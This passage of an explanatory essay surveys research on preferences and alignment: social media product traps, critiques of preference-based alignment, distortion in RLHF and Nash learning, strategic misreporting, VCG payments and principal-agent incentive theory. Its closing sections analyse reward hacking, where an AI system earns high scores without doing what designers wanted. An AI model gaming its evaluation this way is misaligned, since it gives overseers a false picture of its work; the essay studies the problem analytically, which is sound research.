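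The campus-wide deactivation never took place because the researchers did not recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. They acknowledge that their approach may have come close to deception. In the Instagram version, participants put the chance of deactivation at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely did not give less negative valuations.

Another concern is that students could give a negative value only in the question about everyone leaving. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this by assuming that every student who wanted no payment to leave alone would have paid $210 to do so. The average value of individual access was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

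The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at $10, although the average was negative. The order reversed when the researchers asked a hypothetical question about living in a world without the platform, which 57% of Instagram users but only 33% of TikTok users preferred. Individual answers to the hypothetical and paid questions were strongly correlated, but the overall shares evidently depend on whether people are thinking about a month on campus or the whole world. A sizeable group of users seems to be trapped on each platform, but the average loss is much less certain. Dollar valuations also depend on how much money each student has, which matters more when rich and poor people's bids are added together.

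The same reasoning may apply to things people buy. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44% of people who owned a luxury brand's products said they would prefer a world without that brand, and 91% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. These questions were hypothetical, but if the answers are sincere, a sale shows only that someone preferred buying the product to going without it, which doesn't mean the product's existence made them better off.

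A seller can also increase demand by making life worse for people who don't buy. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles. People may buy iPhones to avoid the social stigma of a green bubble, even though the colour doesn't make the iPhone more useful.

### Which preferences should count?

Kleinberg et al. and Bursztyn et al. criticise behaviour as a measure of what people want, but they keep preferences as the goal. Kleinberg et al. look to what people want on reflection, while Bursztyn et al. ask people about a choice that no individual can make alone. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that preferences should be the goal at all.

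Suppose a student asks an AI assistant at two in the morning to write an essay due the next day. The student wants a finished essay, but on reflection might prefer help learning to write one. Sleep might be best for the student's welfare. There are also norms about what a good tutor should do, whatever the student wants.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the dominant approach to AI alignment as "preferentist". This approach assumes that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, and that rational agents maximise expected utility, which is the average of a numerical value over the possible outcomes. On this approach, an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or some combination of preferences if it serves many people. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces RLHF's use of preferences in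 place of values to the economic theory of revealed preference.

Developers know that people make mistakes, and usually treat those mistakes as random. A common model makes the probability of a choice c proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of c).

When β is zero, people choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. The earlier formula for raters comparing two answers is a special case, with the reward score as the utility and β equal to 1. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as data accumulate, but impulses push choices in one direction, so with more data a platform with moreish content would only grow more confident in the wrong conclusion.

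A developer who tries to model the biases too has to assume something about how people go wrong, because observing their behaviour isn't enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour, even combined with a preference for simpler explanations, can't rule out absurd explanations, such as that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. In the engagement model, the assumption is the decision to treat system 2 as the real person.

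An obvious alternative is to use considered preferences, meaning what someone would want if they knew more or had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution that works well when preferences change because a person has learned something. Considered preferences give less guidance when preferences drift, or adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings, because the later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences form partly through interaction with AI systems, so a system could score well on satisfying people by changing what they want.

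Better information does not get people out of a product market trap. A patient, fully informed student could still rationally keep TikTok while preferring that nobody had it. Finding out about that preference requires asking the student about everyone's accounts, not just their own.

A different problem is that a question about people's preferences may not be a question about their welfare. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, users say they would enjoy a language model that could produce copyrighted stories. Their answers may accurately reflect their immediate enjoyment, but not whether they would think such a model was right overall after considering the law and the writers' interests.

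### Norms as the target, and the replies

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A good assistant, in their account, admits uncertainty about what a user wants and doesn't pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It can put the user's deeper values ahead of an immediate request, and it may refuse to harm other people. The researchers still accept reward scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how they would trade quality against cost.

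They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Raters often judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally like it as users. That gives developers a starting point, although flattery can still sway raters. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says that standards for a role may sometimes override preferences, to support people's relationships and institutions as well as their wants.

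Cameron Pattison of Vanderbilt University defends preference-based alignment. Critics complain that it has no fixed principles, settles trade-offs case by case and keeps being revised. Pattison considers these strengths in a complex society whose members disagree. Pattison also argues that developers can make measurable improvements by tackling obvious harms without first agreeing on an ideal. The argument seems strongest for harms that people notice and report. It is less convincing for a feed that people find hard to stop scrolling, because their continued use looks like approval.

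*Position* (2026), a paper from a workshop on pluralistic alignment, claims that AI should not be aligned to people's aggregated preferences, because even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead whole societies into dysfunction. Anyone who accepts this needs a way to judge a society other than by what its members want, and people also disagree about how to do that.

Even if people agreed on the right goal, measuring it would still be a problem. Neth studies this problem in *Against Proxy Optimization* without taking a side on what the goal should be. "True utility" in his model can stand for moral, aesthetic or personal value. He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a proxy that leaves something out, but rejects their main condition for harm, partly because it excludes all cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get.

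Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy must make things worse, because it drives every omitted feature to its minimum.

In the earlier content recommender example, total utility can be at most about 17.3 when diversity is zero. A platform that starts with 4.5 of each of the four attributes has a total utility of 18, so it satisfies Actual Balance. If it then maximises only revenue and engagement quality, its utility falls to about 14.1. Actual Balance is sufficient but not necessary for utility to fall. The earlier starting point had a total of only 16, which fails the condition, yet utility still fell.

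Neth argues that having an AI system learn people's preferences is no easier than choosing a proxy. Under standard consistency assumptions, a set of preferences is equivalent to a utility function, so learning one amounts to learning the other. An AI system can also have perfectly consistent preferences and still do terrible things.

The same difficulty applies to norms. A developer who wants a good assistant still has to score its answers, and the scores may leave out part of what makes an assistant good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that stated preferences are only information about what people care about, and they would optimise reward scores only for narrow tasks. Neth's results also concern only the long run. He suggests stopping optimisation once true utility starts to fall, which requires knowing only whether it is rising or falling, but a platform could not learn even that from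 session lengths alone.

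## What is lost when many people's preferences become one objective?

A company that knew exactly what each user wanted might still have to choose one thing for all of them. Suppose three people use the same AI assistant, which can answer in style A or style B. On a scale from 0 to 1, two of them value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The third values A at 0 and B at 1. A majority vote picks A, which gives the three an average of 0.40, while B would have given them 0.67. All three voted for the style they preferred, but the vote didn't record how strongly they preferred it.

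Averaging these values assumes that 0.6 means as much to one person as to another. This assumption is debatable and can't be tested with votes or purchases, but anyone who calls a joint choice bad on average has to make some version of it.

### Distortion

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, measures this loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility obtained. In the example, distortion is 0.67/0.40, or about 1.67. A method that loses nothing has a distortion of 1. Researchers usually rate a method by its worst-case distortion.

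*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies the measure to AI training. In its model, users have utilities between 0 and 1 and make random errors when they compare two answers. Their choices follow the formula that reward models use, but with each user's own utilities multiplied by β, which represents how reliably people choose what they value more and is the same for everyone. The model covers a single prompt and an unlimited number of comparisons, so none of the loss comes from a shortage of data.

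The errors are useful because people make fewer of them when they care more about the choice, and choose almost at random when they are nearly indifferent. If β is 4.6, a user picks their worst possible answer over their best possible one only 1% of the time. In the three-user example, the first two users then choose A about 61% of the time and the third chooses B 99% of the time, so B wins about 59% of all comparisons. A wins most comparisons only if β is above about 11.

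But win rates are still an imperfect guide to intensity. With β at 4.6, a utility gap of 0.1 moves a user's choices 11 percentage points away from an even split, and a gap ten times as large moves them only 49 points. Strong preferences therefore count for too little. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user provides one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

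(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6.

In a population like the one used in the proof, about 2.3% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Votes then split evenly between any two answers, so no amount of data can identify the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.023 and the others average just under 0.01.

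### How three training methods compare

RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, as if they all came from one person. When nothing limits how far training can move the language model, RLHF chooses the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons, a voting rule called the Borda count. With β at 4.6, its worst-case distortion is above 2.34 but no more than about 5.5. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, gives the same results in this analysis.

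Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of comparisons. Its distortion never exceeds 2.34 at this β, which is the best possible guarantee. It keeps this guarantee when the developer limits drift from the starting model, whereas RLHF's worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β.

The following example is adapted from their proof. Among 96% of users, a popular answer is worth 1, a decent answer 0.22 and a niche answer 0. The other 4% value the niche answer at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve the popular answer, which easily beats both of the others. But the niche answer beats it slightly more often (4.9% of the time) than the decent answer does (4.6%), so RLHF gives the niche answer a higher reward than the decent one. If the starting model almost never gives the popular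 answer, and the limit on drift keeps it that way, RLHF trains the model to give the niche answer instead of the decent one. Average utility is then 0.04, whereas the decent answer would have given about 0.21. Nash learning compares the decent and niche answers directly, and the decent answer wins about 70% of those comparisons.

RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the pairs that users compare are not drawn independently. These are worst cases, not measurements of real assistants. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how RLHF performs when the answers being compared come from the starting model, a condition that would rule out this example. Even Nash learning's guarantee weakens as β rises, because perfectly consistent choices contain no information about how strong a preference is.

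### Guarantees for groups, and for the people who lose

A good average for the whole population can hide bad results for some people. When the provider knows something about each user, it can give different people different answers. If half of users value only the first of two answers and half value only the second, giving everyone the same mix of the two yields an average utility of 0.5, but giving each half the answer it values raises the average to 1.

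*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash learning guarantee to many groups at once. The groups may overlap, so one person can be both young and a coffee expert. The method keeps a mix of answers for each group, blends these mixes for someone who belongs to several groups, and updates them after each comparison. With enough data, every group gets the same worst-case guarantee relative to the best single mix for that group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the drift limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

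The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The highest distortion in any of six groups averaged 1.08 with the method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which learns one mix for everybody. Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, so for the group that fared worst, Nash learning did worse than ignoring preferences. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at a reserved sample, and the size of the gain may depend on that choice. In a second test, an AI model played different personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The corresponding figures were 1.07 and 1.36.

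This remedy requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and it doesn't help when everyone has to live with the same decision, such as a rule for allocating donated kidneys. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies such decisions and compares each person's welfare with what they would get from a random choice between the options. In data from 2,387 people who compared AI answers, both RLHF and the policy with the highest possible average welfare left some people worse off than a random choice would have.

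A designer can protect people who would lose out by maximising the average subject to a minimum for each person. Mathematically, this has the same effect as giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. It can also lower the average substantially. In the three-user example, always choosing B leaves the first two users at 0.5, slightly below the 0.55 they would expect from a coin flip. If nobody may do worse than a coin flip, the only option is to flip the coin, and the average falls from 0.67 to 0.53. Letting each person lose up to 0.02 allows B to be chosen 70% of the time and raises the average to about 0.59. Wojtowicz and colleagues found a similar pattern in the data on AI answers, where stricter minimums lowered the average and a small number of people accounted for the drop.

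### When money is the measure

A bid partly reflects how strongly someone wants something, because a person who cares more can offer more, but it also depends on how much money they have. It is roughly the benefit the person expects divided by what a dollar is worth to them.

Suppose two people want the last appointment with a medical specialist. The appointment would give the poorer person 400 units of welfare and the richer person 200. A dollar is worth 4 units to the poorer person and 1 unit to the richer one, so the poorer person bids $100 and the richer one bids $200. An auction gives the appointment to the richer person, who would benefit half as much from it.

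The auction can still be the better choice if the payment is redistributed. Suppose the winner pays the losing bid of $100. If all of it goes to the poorer person, they gain 400 units and the winner keeps a net gain of 100, for a total of 500. Giving the poorer person the appointment for free produces only 400. This is the standard economic argument for letting markets allocate goods and redistributing money separately. But the organiser may not know who is poor, and anyone can claim to be. If the organiser splits the $100 equally instead, the total is 350, and the free appointment is better.

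Economists have worked on this problem since at least 1977, when Martin Weitzman observed that departing from competitive allocation can help with redistribution (recounted in *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution*, 2026). *Inequality and Market Design* (Dworczak, 2024) sets out a simple version of the current theory. The designer gives each person a welfare weight, the social value of one more dollar in that person's hands. The designer can't observe the weights but knows how they tend to vary with willingness to pay. If people who bid less tend to be poorer, a low bid is a sign of a high weight.

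In Dworczak's main example, willingness to pay is spread evenly over a range, and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. Selling at a single price is then the best policy as long as the expected weight at every level of willingness to pay is no more than twice the average. The best price is usually not the cost of production, however. If willingness to pay runs from $0 to $100, the rule is

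price = cost + (1 − Λ) × (100 − price),

where Λ is the average weight of the people who buy, and the average weight of everyone is 1. With a cost of $20 and a Λ of 0.6, the price is about $43. The extra $23 works like a tax on better-off buyers that pays for everyone's equal share. If buyers are needier than average, Λ is above 1 and the formula gives a subsidy instead.

When the expected weight exceeds twice the average somewhere, it can be best to add a cheaper option that is rationed by lottery. People willing to pay the most still choose the guaranteed option at full price, which helps fund the cheaper one. Rationing wastes some of the good on people who value it less, so it is worthwhile only if inequality is large and bids are strong evidence of it. Dworczak concludes that rationing is a mistake if bids differ mainly because tastes differ. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation*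 (2024) makes the related point that high bidders can need money more than low bidders only if their high bids are mostly due to taste rather than income.

Sellers' prices have the same problem in reverse. A seller desperate for cash will accept very little, which reflects their poverty more than how little they value what they are selling. In *Redistribution through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) give the example of Iran, which has the only legal market for kidneys and sets a minimum price partly out of concern for donors' welfare. They find that such price controls can be part of the best policy when sellers differ greatly in wealth. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, notes that the controls also prevent some worthwhile trades, and that the sellers who find a buyer aren't always the ones who should.

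### Reasons to misreport

People who know that their answers shape the result may do better by not answering honestly. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tested this with a custom music player. Participants who were told that its algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants who were told that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half said that they adapt their behaviour to recommendation systems in real life, and some ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it. Such users may get better recommendations, but the platform can no longer assume that any single click shows what the user wants.

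With a shared system, one person's misreport can harm others. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, described here with invented labels. One rater cares only about how brief an answer is, and the other only about how friendly it is. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both features, and a curt one scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for friendliness. If both raters are honest, the balanced answer wins with a total of 1. But the first rater can pretend to dislike friendliness as much as they like brevity. This cancels out the other rater's preference, and the curt answer wins. The first rater's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

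A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. One such method is to pick a person at random and do what they want, since lying could only get that person something worse. But this again ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. In the opening example, it would choose A two-thirds of the time, for an average of 0.49. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the method's worst-case distortion has no upper limit. In four real datasets, on subjects including kidney allocation and AI answers, however, it lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.

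They also prove that, if the training questions match those in use, a model fitted to pooled feedback has the same average effect as picking a rater at random for each question and copying their choice. When raters' choices are fully consistent, this means they do best by answering honestly. That seems to conflict with *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which cites research showing that RLHF's implicit Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport. The difference appears to depend on how the fitted model is used. If it simply reproduces the raters' split, a vote can only make the answer it supports more likely. If the developer instead uses it to train the assistant to give the highest-scoring answer, a rater can help a favourite by marking down its closest rival.

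Methods that try to maximise total welfare can face a severe trade-off between resisting manipulation and achieving high welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single strategic rater can make the output of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But they also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of raters (so at most a tenth with ten raters).

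Their proposed compromise takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature instead of the average. If three raters give brevity weights of 0, 0.3 and 1, the third gains nothing by claiming 10, because the median is still 0.3. They prove that the possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater provides more comparisons, and that with many raters and enough data the result approaches the best policy. These guarantees require that the developer can adjust each feature independently and that the comparisons cover the full range of possible behaviour. The median also has to be close to the average, which it isn't in the opening example. The users' preferences for B over A are −0.1, −0.1 and 1, so the median is −0.1 and the method would choose A, just as the majority did.

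### Paying people to be honest

Payments can give people a reason to report their preferences honestly while still taking into account how strong those preferences are. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) finds that without payments, groups that jointly train a model usually gain by misreporting what they want. The classic solution is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which chooses the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss their presence causes everyone else.

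Suppose the three users from the opening example value A at $6, $6 and $0, and B at $5, $5 and $10. B wins by $20 to $12. Without the third user, A would have won and given the other two $12 instead of $10, so the third user pays the $2 difference. The others pay nothing, because B would have won without either of them. If the first user falsely claimed to value A at $15, A would win by $21 to $20. The other two would get $6 from A instead of $15 from B, so the first user would pay the $9 difference for an outcome they value at only $6.

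*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) adapts the VCG mechanism to people who can't put an exact price on what they want. In its main example, a grid operator pays households to shift their electricity use. Each household repeatedly chooses which of two arrangements it prefers, and the operator estimates the household's costs from these choices. The limits on what a household can gain by lying and what an honest one can lose by taking part both shrink roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so asking four times as many roughly halves them. The method assumes that costs depend in a simple way on known features and that people can weigh those costs against money.

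The payments also have drawbacks. The $2 in the example can't simply go back to the three users, because a refund that depended on their own reports could make lying profitable again. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) describes rules that return part of the surplus by basing each person's refund on other people's bids. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical for AI feedback.

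A more basic problem is that VCG measures preferences in dollars, so it favours the rich even when everyone is honest. If a dollar matters ten times as much to the third user, they would pay only $1 for the same benefit from B. A then wins by $12 to $11, as it did in the majority vote.

### Honest reports that misstate welfare

In all these methods, a report is truthful if it matches the preferences a person would act on. The methods can't correct those preferences. A TikTok user who gives an honest price for access may still wish the app didn't exist, and an impulsive user may be truthful in reporting that they want another video.

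People may not have a settled preference to report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people to compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Developers might not notice bad data either. In Wu's tests on reward models, corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but barely changed the standard accuracy score.

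Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether answers express real preferences before deciding how to combine them. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. But those raters then have no say in the result, and inconsistency alone isn't enough to tell whether a rater had no real opinion or found the cases difficult.

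## What happens when someone is paid by an incomplete measure?

A principal who pays someone else to do work may know exactly what it wants, but it can base the pay only on what it can record. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995; first published in 1975), a classic of management research, collects cases in which the behavior rewarded was not the behavior wanted.

The health claims division of an American insurance company counted returned cheques and letters of complaint to judge how accurately its staff paid claims. Customers complained when they received too little, but often kept quiet when they received too much. New employees soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" The annual pay rise did little to correct this. Outstanding workers got 5%, almost everyone else got 4%, and people whom other firms might have dismissed got 3%. But anyone who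 was late or absent three times in six months lost the whole rise. Kerr remarks that the firm hoped for performance but got attendance, because that was what it rewarded.

Kerr attributes such cases partly to managers' liking for simple numerical standards and partly to some parts of a job being easier to see than others. He also suspects that some principals are quietly getting what they wanted. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend some of the organisations that Kerr criticised. They argue that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and may sensibly reward one while hoping for the other.

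### When tasks compete for attention

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why most employees received a fixed wage when economic theory at the time implied that firms should tie pay to any good measure of output. They argued that a bonus affects which tasks employees focus on as well as how hard they work. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get more work on basic skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover.

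Suppose the school can measure effort on tested skills, with some noise, but can't measure effort on anything else. The best bonus per unit of tested effort is then

bonus = (B₁ − cB₂) / (1 + risk term).

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on tested skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on untested skills. The number c is how much effort on untested skills the teacher drops for each extra unit of effort on tested skills. The risk term grows with the noise in the scores and with the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay.

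Suppose, as an invented example, that scores are perfectly accurate, so the risk term is zero, and that an extra hour on either kind of skill is worth $40. If each extra hour on tested skills displaces half an hour on the rest, the best bonus is $20 an hour. If the untested skills are worth $80 an hour, the best bonus is zero, even though the scores are accurate and the teacher would respond to the money. At $120 the formula gives minus $20, so the school would want to penalise high scores. Teachers could easily avoid the penalty by letting scores fall, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that zero can then be the best the school can do. The two kinds of teaching can also help each other. If an extra hour on tested skills led the teacher to spend half an hour more on the rest, the best bonus in the first case would rise to $60.

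This assumes that teachers do some untested work without being paid extra for it. If they did none, a bonus would have no untested work to displace. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore assume that people enjoy working up to a point, and need incentives only to work more than that.

Holmstrom and Milgrom get a sharper result for home renovation. Contracts with builders rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. In their model, a builder on a fixed fee willingly supplies a certain amount of attention and doesn't mind how the homeowner wants it divided between speed and care. Any bonus for speed, however small, moves all of that attention to speed, so a fixed fee is best if careless work is worthless to the homeowner. Commercial contracts do often reward punctuality, which they think is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality.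 The all-or-nothing response depends on the builder's indifference, and a builder who took some pride in careful work would respond more gradually, as the teacher does.

An employer can also encourage unmeasured work by limiting what competes with it for a worker's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that firms will restrict private business during office hours most tightly for employees whose work is hard to measure. Salespeople on commission need less restriction because they already have a reason to spend their time selling. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that a firm with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. It can then offer the first worker a strong incentive without drawing attention away from the second worker's tasks.

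### How strong should the incentive be?

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that reward an agent for something other than the principal's own objective. Such contracts generally fall short of the best possible result, even if the agent doesn't mind risk, and a simple version of the theory shows by how much.

A principal pays an agent who divides effort among several tasks. The list a gives the amount of effort on each task, f gives the value to the principal of a unit of effort on each task, and g gives the amount that a unit adds to the measure. The total value is f·a, the sum of each task's effort multiplied by its entry in f. The measure is g·a, calculated the same way. Effort costs the agent |a|²/2, where |a|² is the sum of the squared amounts, so each further unit on a task costs more than the last. The agent receives a fixed wage plus an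 amount s, the incentive strength, for each unit of the measure.

The agent chooses a to maximise s(g·a) − |a|²/2, and the solution is

a = sg.

The surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. Pay doesn't enter into it because it only moves money from one party to the other. Substituting sg for a gives

surplus = s(f·g) − s²|g|²/2,

which is highest when

s = f·g / |g|².

If the principal could pay for value directly, the agent would choose a = f and the surplus would be |f|²/2, known as the first-best surplus. If the principal instead pays by the measure g and chooses the best s, the surplus is the first-best surplus times cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. Only the direction of g affects this surplus, because the principal can adjust s to offset any rescaling of g.

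If two tasks are equally valuable but only the first is measured, then f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). The angle between them is 45 degrees, and the first-best surplus is 1. With s = 1, the agent puts one unit of effort into the first task and none into the second, and the surplus is 0.5, the most this measure allows. With s = 2, the work is worth 2 and costs 2, so the surplus is zero. With s = 3, the work is worth 3 and costs 4.5, so the surplus is −1.5. The principal has to cover the agent's costs or the agent will leave, so it pays at least 4.5 for work worth 3. A principal that understood the measure would have no reason to set s that high on its own, but competition can push incentives higher.

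The agent in this example ignores the second task at every s, because only pay motivates it. The loss at s = 3 comes entirely from too much work on the first task. In the teaching and renovation examples, by contrast, a bonus takes effort away from work people would otherwise have done.

The same formulas apply to measures that an agent can inflate. Suppose the first activity is real work and the second is manipulating the accounts, which adds no value but raises the measure as much as real work does. Then f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The best s is 0.5, which yields a surplus of 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. At s = 1, the agent spends as much effort on the accounts as on the work, and the surplus is zero.

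Noise is a separate problem, and Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, rates measures by both distortion and noise. If the measure has random error with variance σ² and the agent's aversion to risk is r, uncertain pay adds a cost of rs²σ²/2 and the best incentive s falls to f·g / (|g|² + rσ²). Suppose the principal with two equally valuable tasks could replace its exact measure of the first task with a noisy measure of both, so that g = (1, 1) and rσ² = 2. The best s is then 0.5 and the surplus is again 0.5, so the noisy measure is as good as the exact one, and it would be better if it had less noise.

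A supervisor's judgement can take in things that nobody counts. But an employer can break a promise to reward work that the supervisor judges to be good, because no court can check that judgement. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, show that better objective measures can sometimes make it worthwhile to rely more on judgement, because they make the working relationship more valuable and so give the employer more to lose by breaking its word. *Incentives in Organizations*, a survey of this literature, sums up the models of objective measurement as showing that firms get what they pay for.

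### Evidence from workplaces and courts

Kerr gives an example from Broward County, Florida, where a court appointed three experts to examine each elderly or disabled person whose competence was in question. A psychiatrist earned $325 for finding the person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent, although the examination was the same. Court-appointed lawyers received $325 if their client lost and $175 if the client won. Of the 598 cases that the county began and completed in 1993, 570 (about 95%) ended in a finding of incapacity.

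The fees and verdicts don't show how many verdicts the fees changed. Families and officials may start such proceedings mostly when someone is already badly impaired, in which case a high rate would be correct. Kerr gives no comparison with a county that paid a flat fee, or with Broward before it adopted these fees. The fees clearly gave examiners a reason to favour one answer, but their effect could be anything from negligible to very large.

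There is better evidence that firms weaken incentives when measurement is poor. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies by Anderson and Schmittlein of electronic component makers. Many of these companies sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure each salesperson's sales. In-house selling was also more common where work other than selling, such as promoting new products, mattered more.

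Fast-food chains show a similar contrast between people doing almost the same job. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees of firms such as McDonald's and Burger King paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the business and loses money if its reputation suffers, so a strong incentive to sell today is less dangerous. These patterns fit the theory, but other differences between owners and employees could also contribute to them. They show which contracts firms chose, but not how much a firm would have lost with a different one.

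### A reward function as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this body of work to AI. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The paper compares the reward function to a complete contingent contract, which would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write such a contract. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

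Reward functions have gaps for many of the same reasons as contracts. Designers can't think of every situation, and covering the ones they do think of takes time. Current methods can't teach a system some of the things designers care about, much as courts can't verify some contract terms. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable, so it is more useful to ask how to design a good incomplete reward. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this view to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of request and answer.

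Some of the economic advice applies directly to AI design. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone on the way. For a self-driving car, speed is easy to reward but cooperation with other drivers is not. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designer may need to reward speed less than they could, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperation still has some effect on how the car drives.

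When an agent's unmeasured decisions matter most, economists often recommend selling the agent the business, as in franchising, so that the agent bears all the consequences. The equivalent for an AI system would be a reward based on much broader results than the immediate task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether a program that tags photographs on a social network should also be rewarded for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. Google's software had labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all of these measures. But revenue and network size are proxies too. A network can keep growing while many of its users would prefer that it didn't exist, as the TikTok survey found, and a program rewarded for growth would still be rewarded.

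### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns high scores without doing what its designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) set out to prove that reward hacking is unavoidable. They assume that the quality of work has several dimensions, that an evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to evaluation, and that the agent's resources are limited.

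They then describe the agent as maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. The principal's true weight on quality i is wᵢ and the evaluation's weight is rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, as opposed to the principal's real goal, drives the agent. The agent's own weight is

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for measured qualities, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for unmeasured ones.

An agent paid by an incomplete measure gives the unmeasured qualities a smaller share of attention than they should get. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into them than is ideal, and that the overall result is worse than the ideal.

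The proof shows that some distortion is certain under its assumptions, but it sets no minimum on the resulting loss. Suppose two qualities matter equally but only the first is measured, r₁ equals w₁, and each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of effort is 50–50. At λ = 0.1, the agent splits its effort about 55–45 and loses roughly 0.1% of the achievable value. At λ = 0.5, the split is 80–20 and the loss is about 5%. At λ = 0.9, the split is 99–1 and the loss is about 23%.

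The conclusion also depends on an assumption beyond the four premises, which is that every unmeasured quality has a reward weight of exactly zero. Wang and Huang thereby exclude the case where an evaluation reports a single number equal to the true value of the work (g = f in the earlier model). Such an evaluation would have only one dimension but would cause no distortion. They consider the objection that one overall score could cover everything, and reply that a single score controls only one direction of improvement. But one direction is enough if it is the right one. In practice, nobody knows how to build such a score, but that is a weaker claim than that finite evaluation makes reward hacking inevitable.

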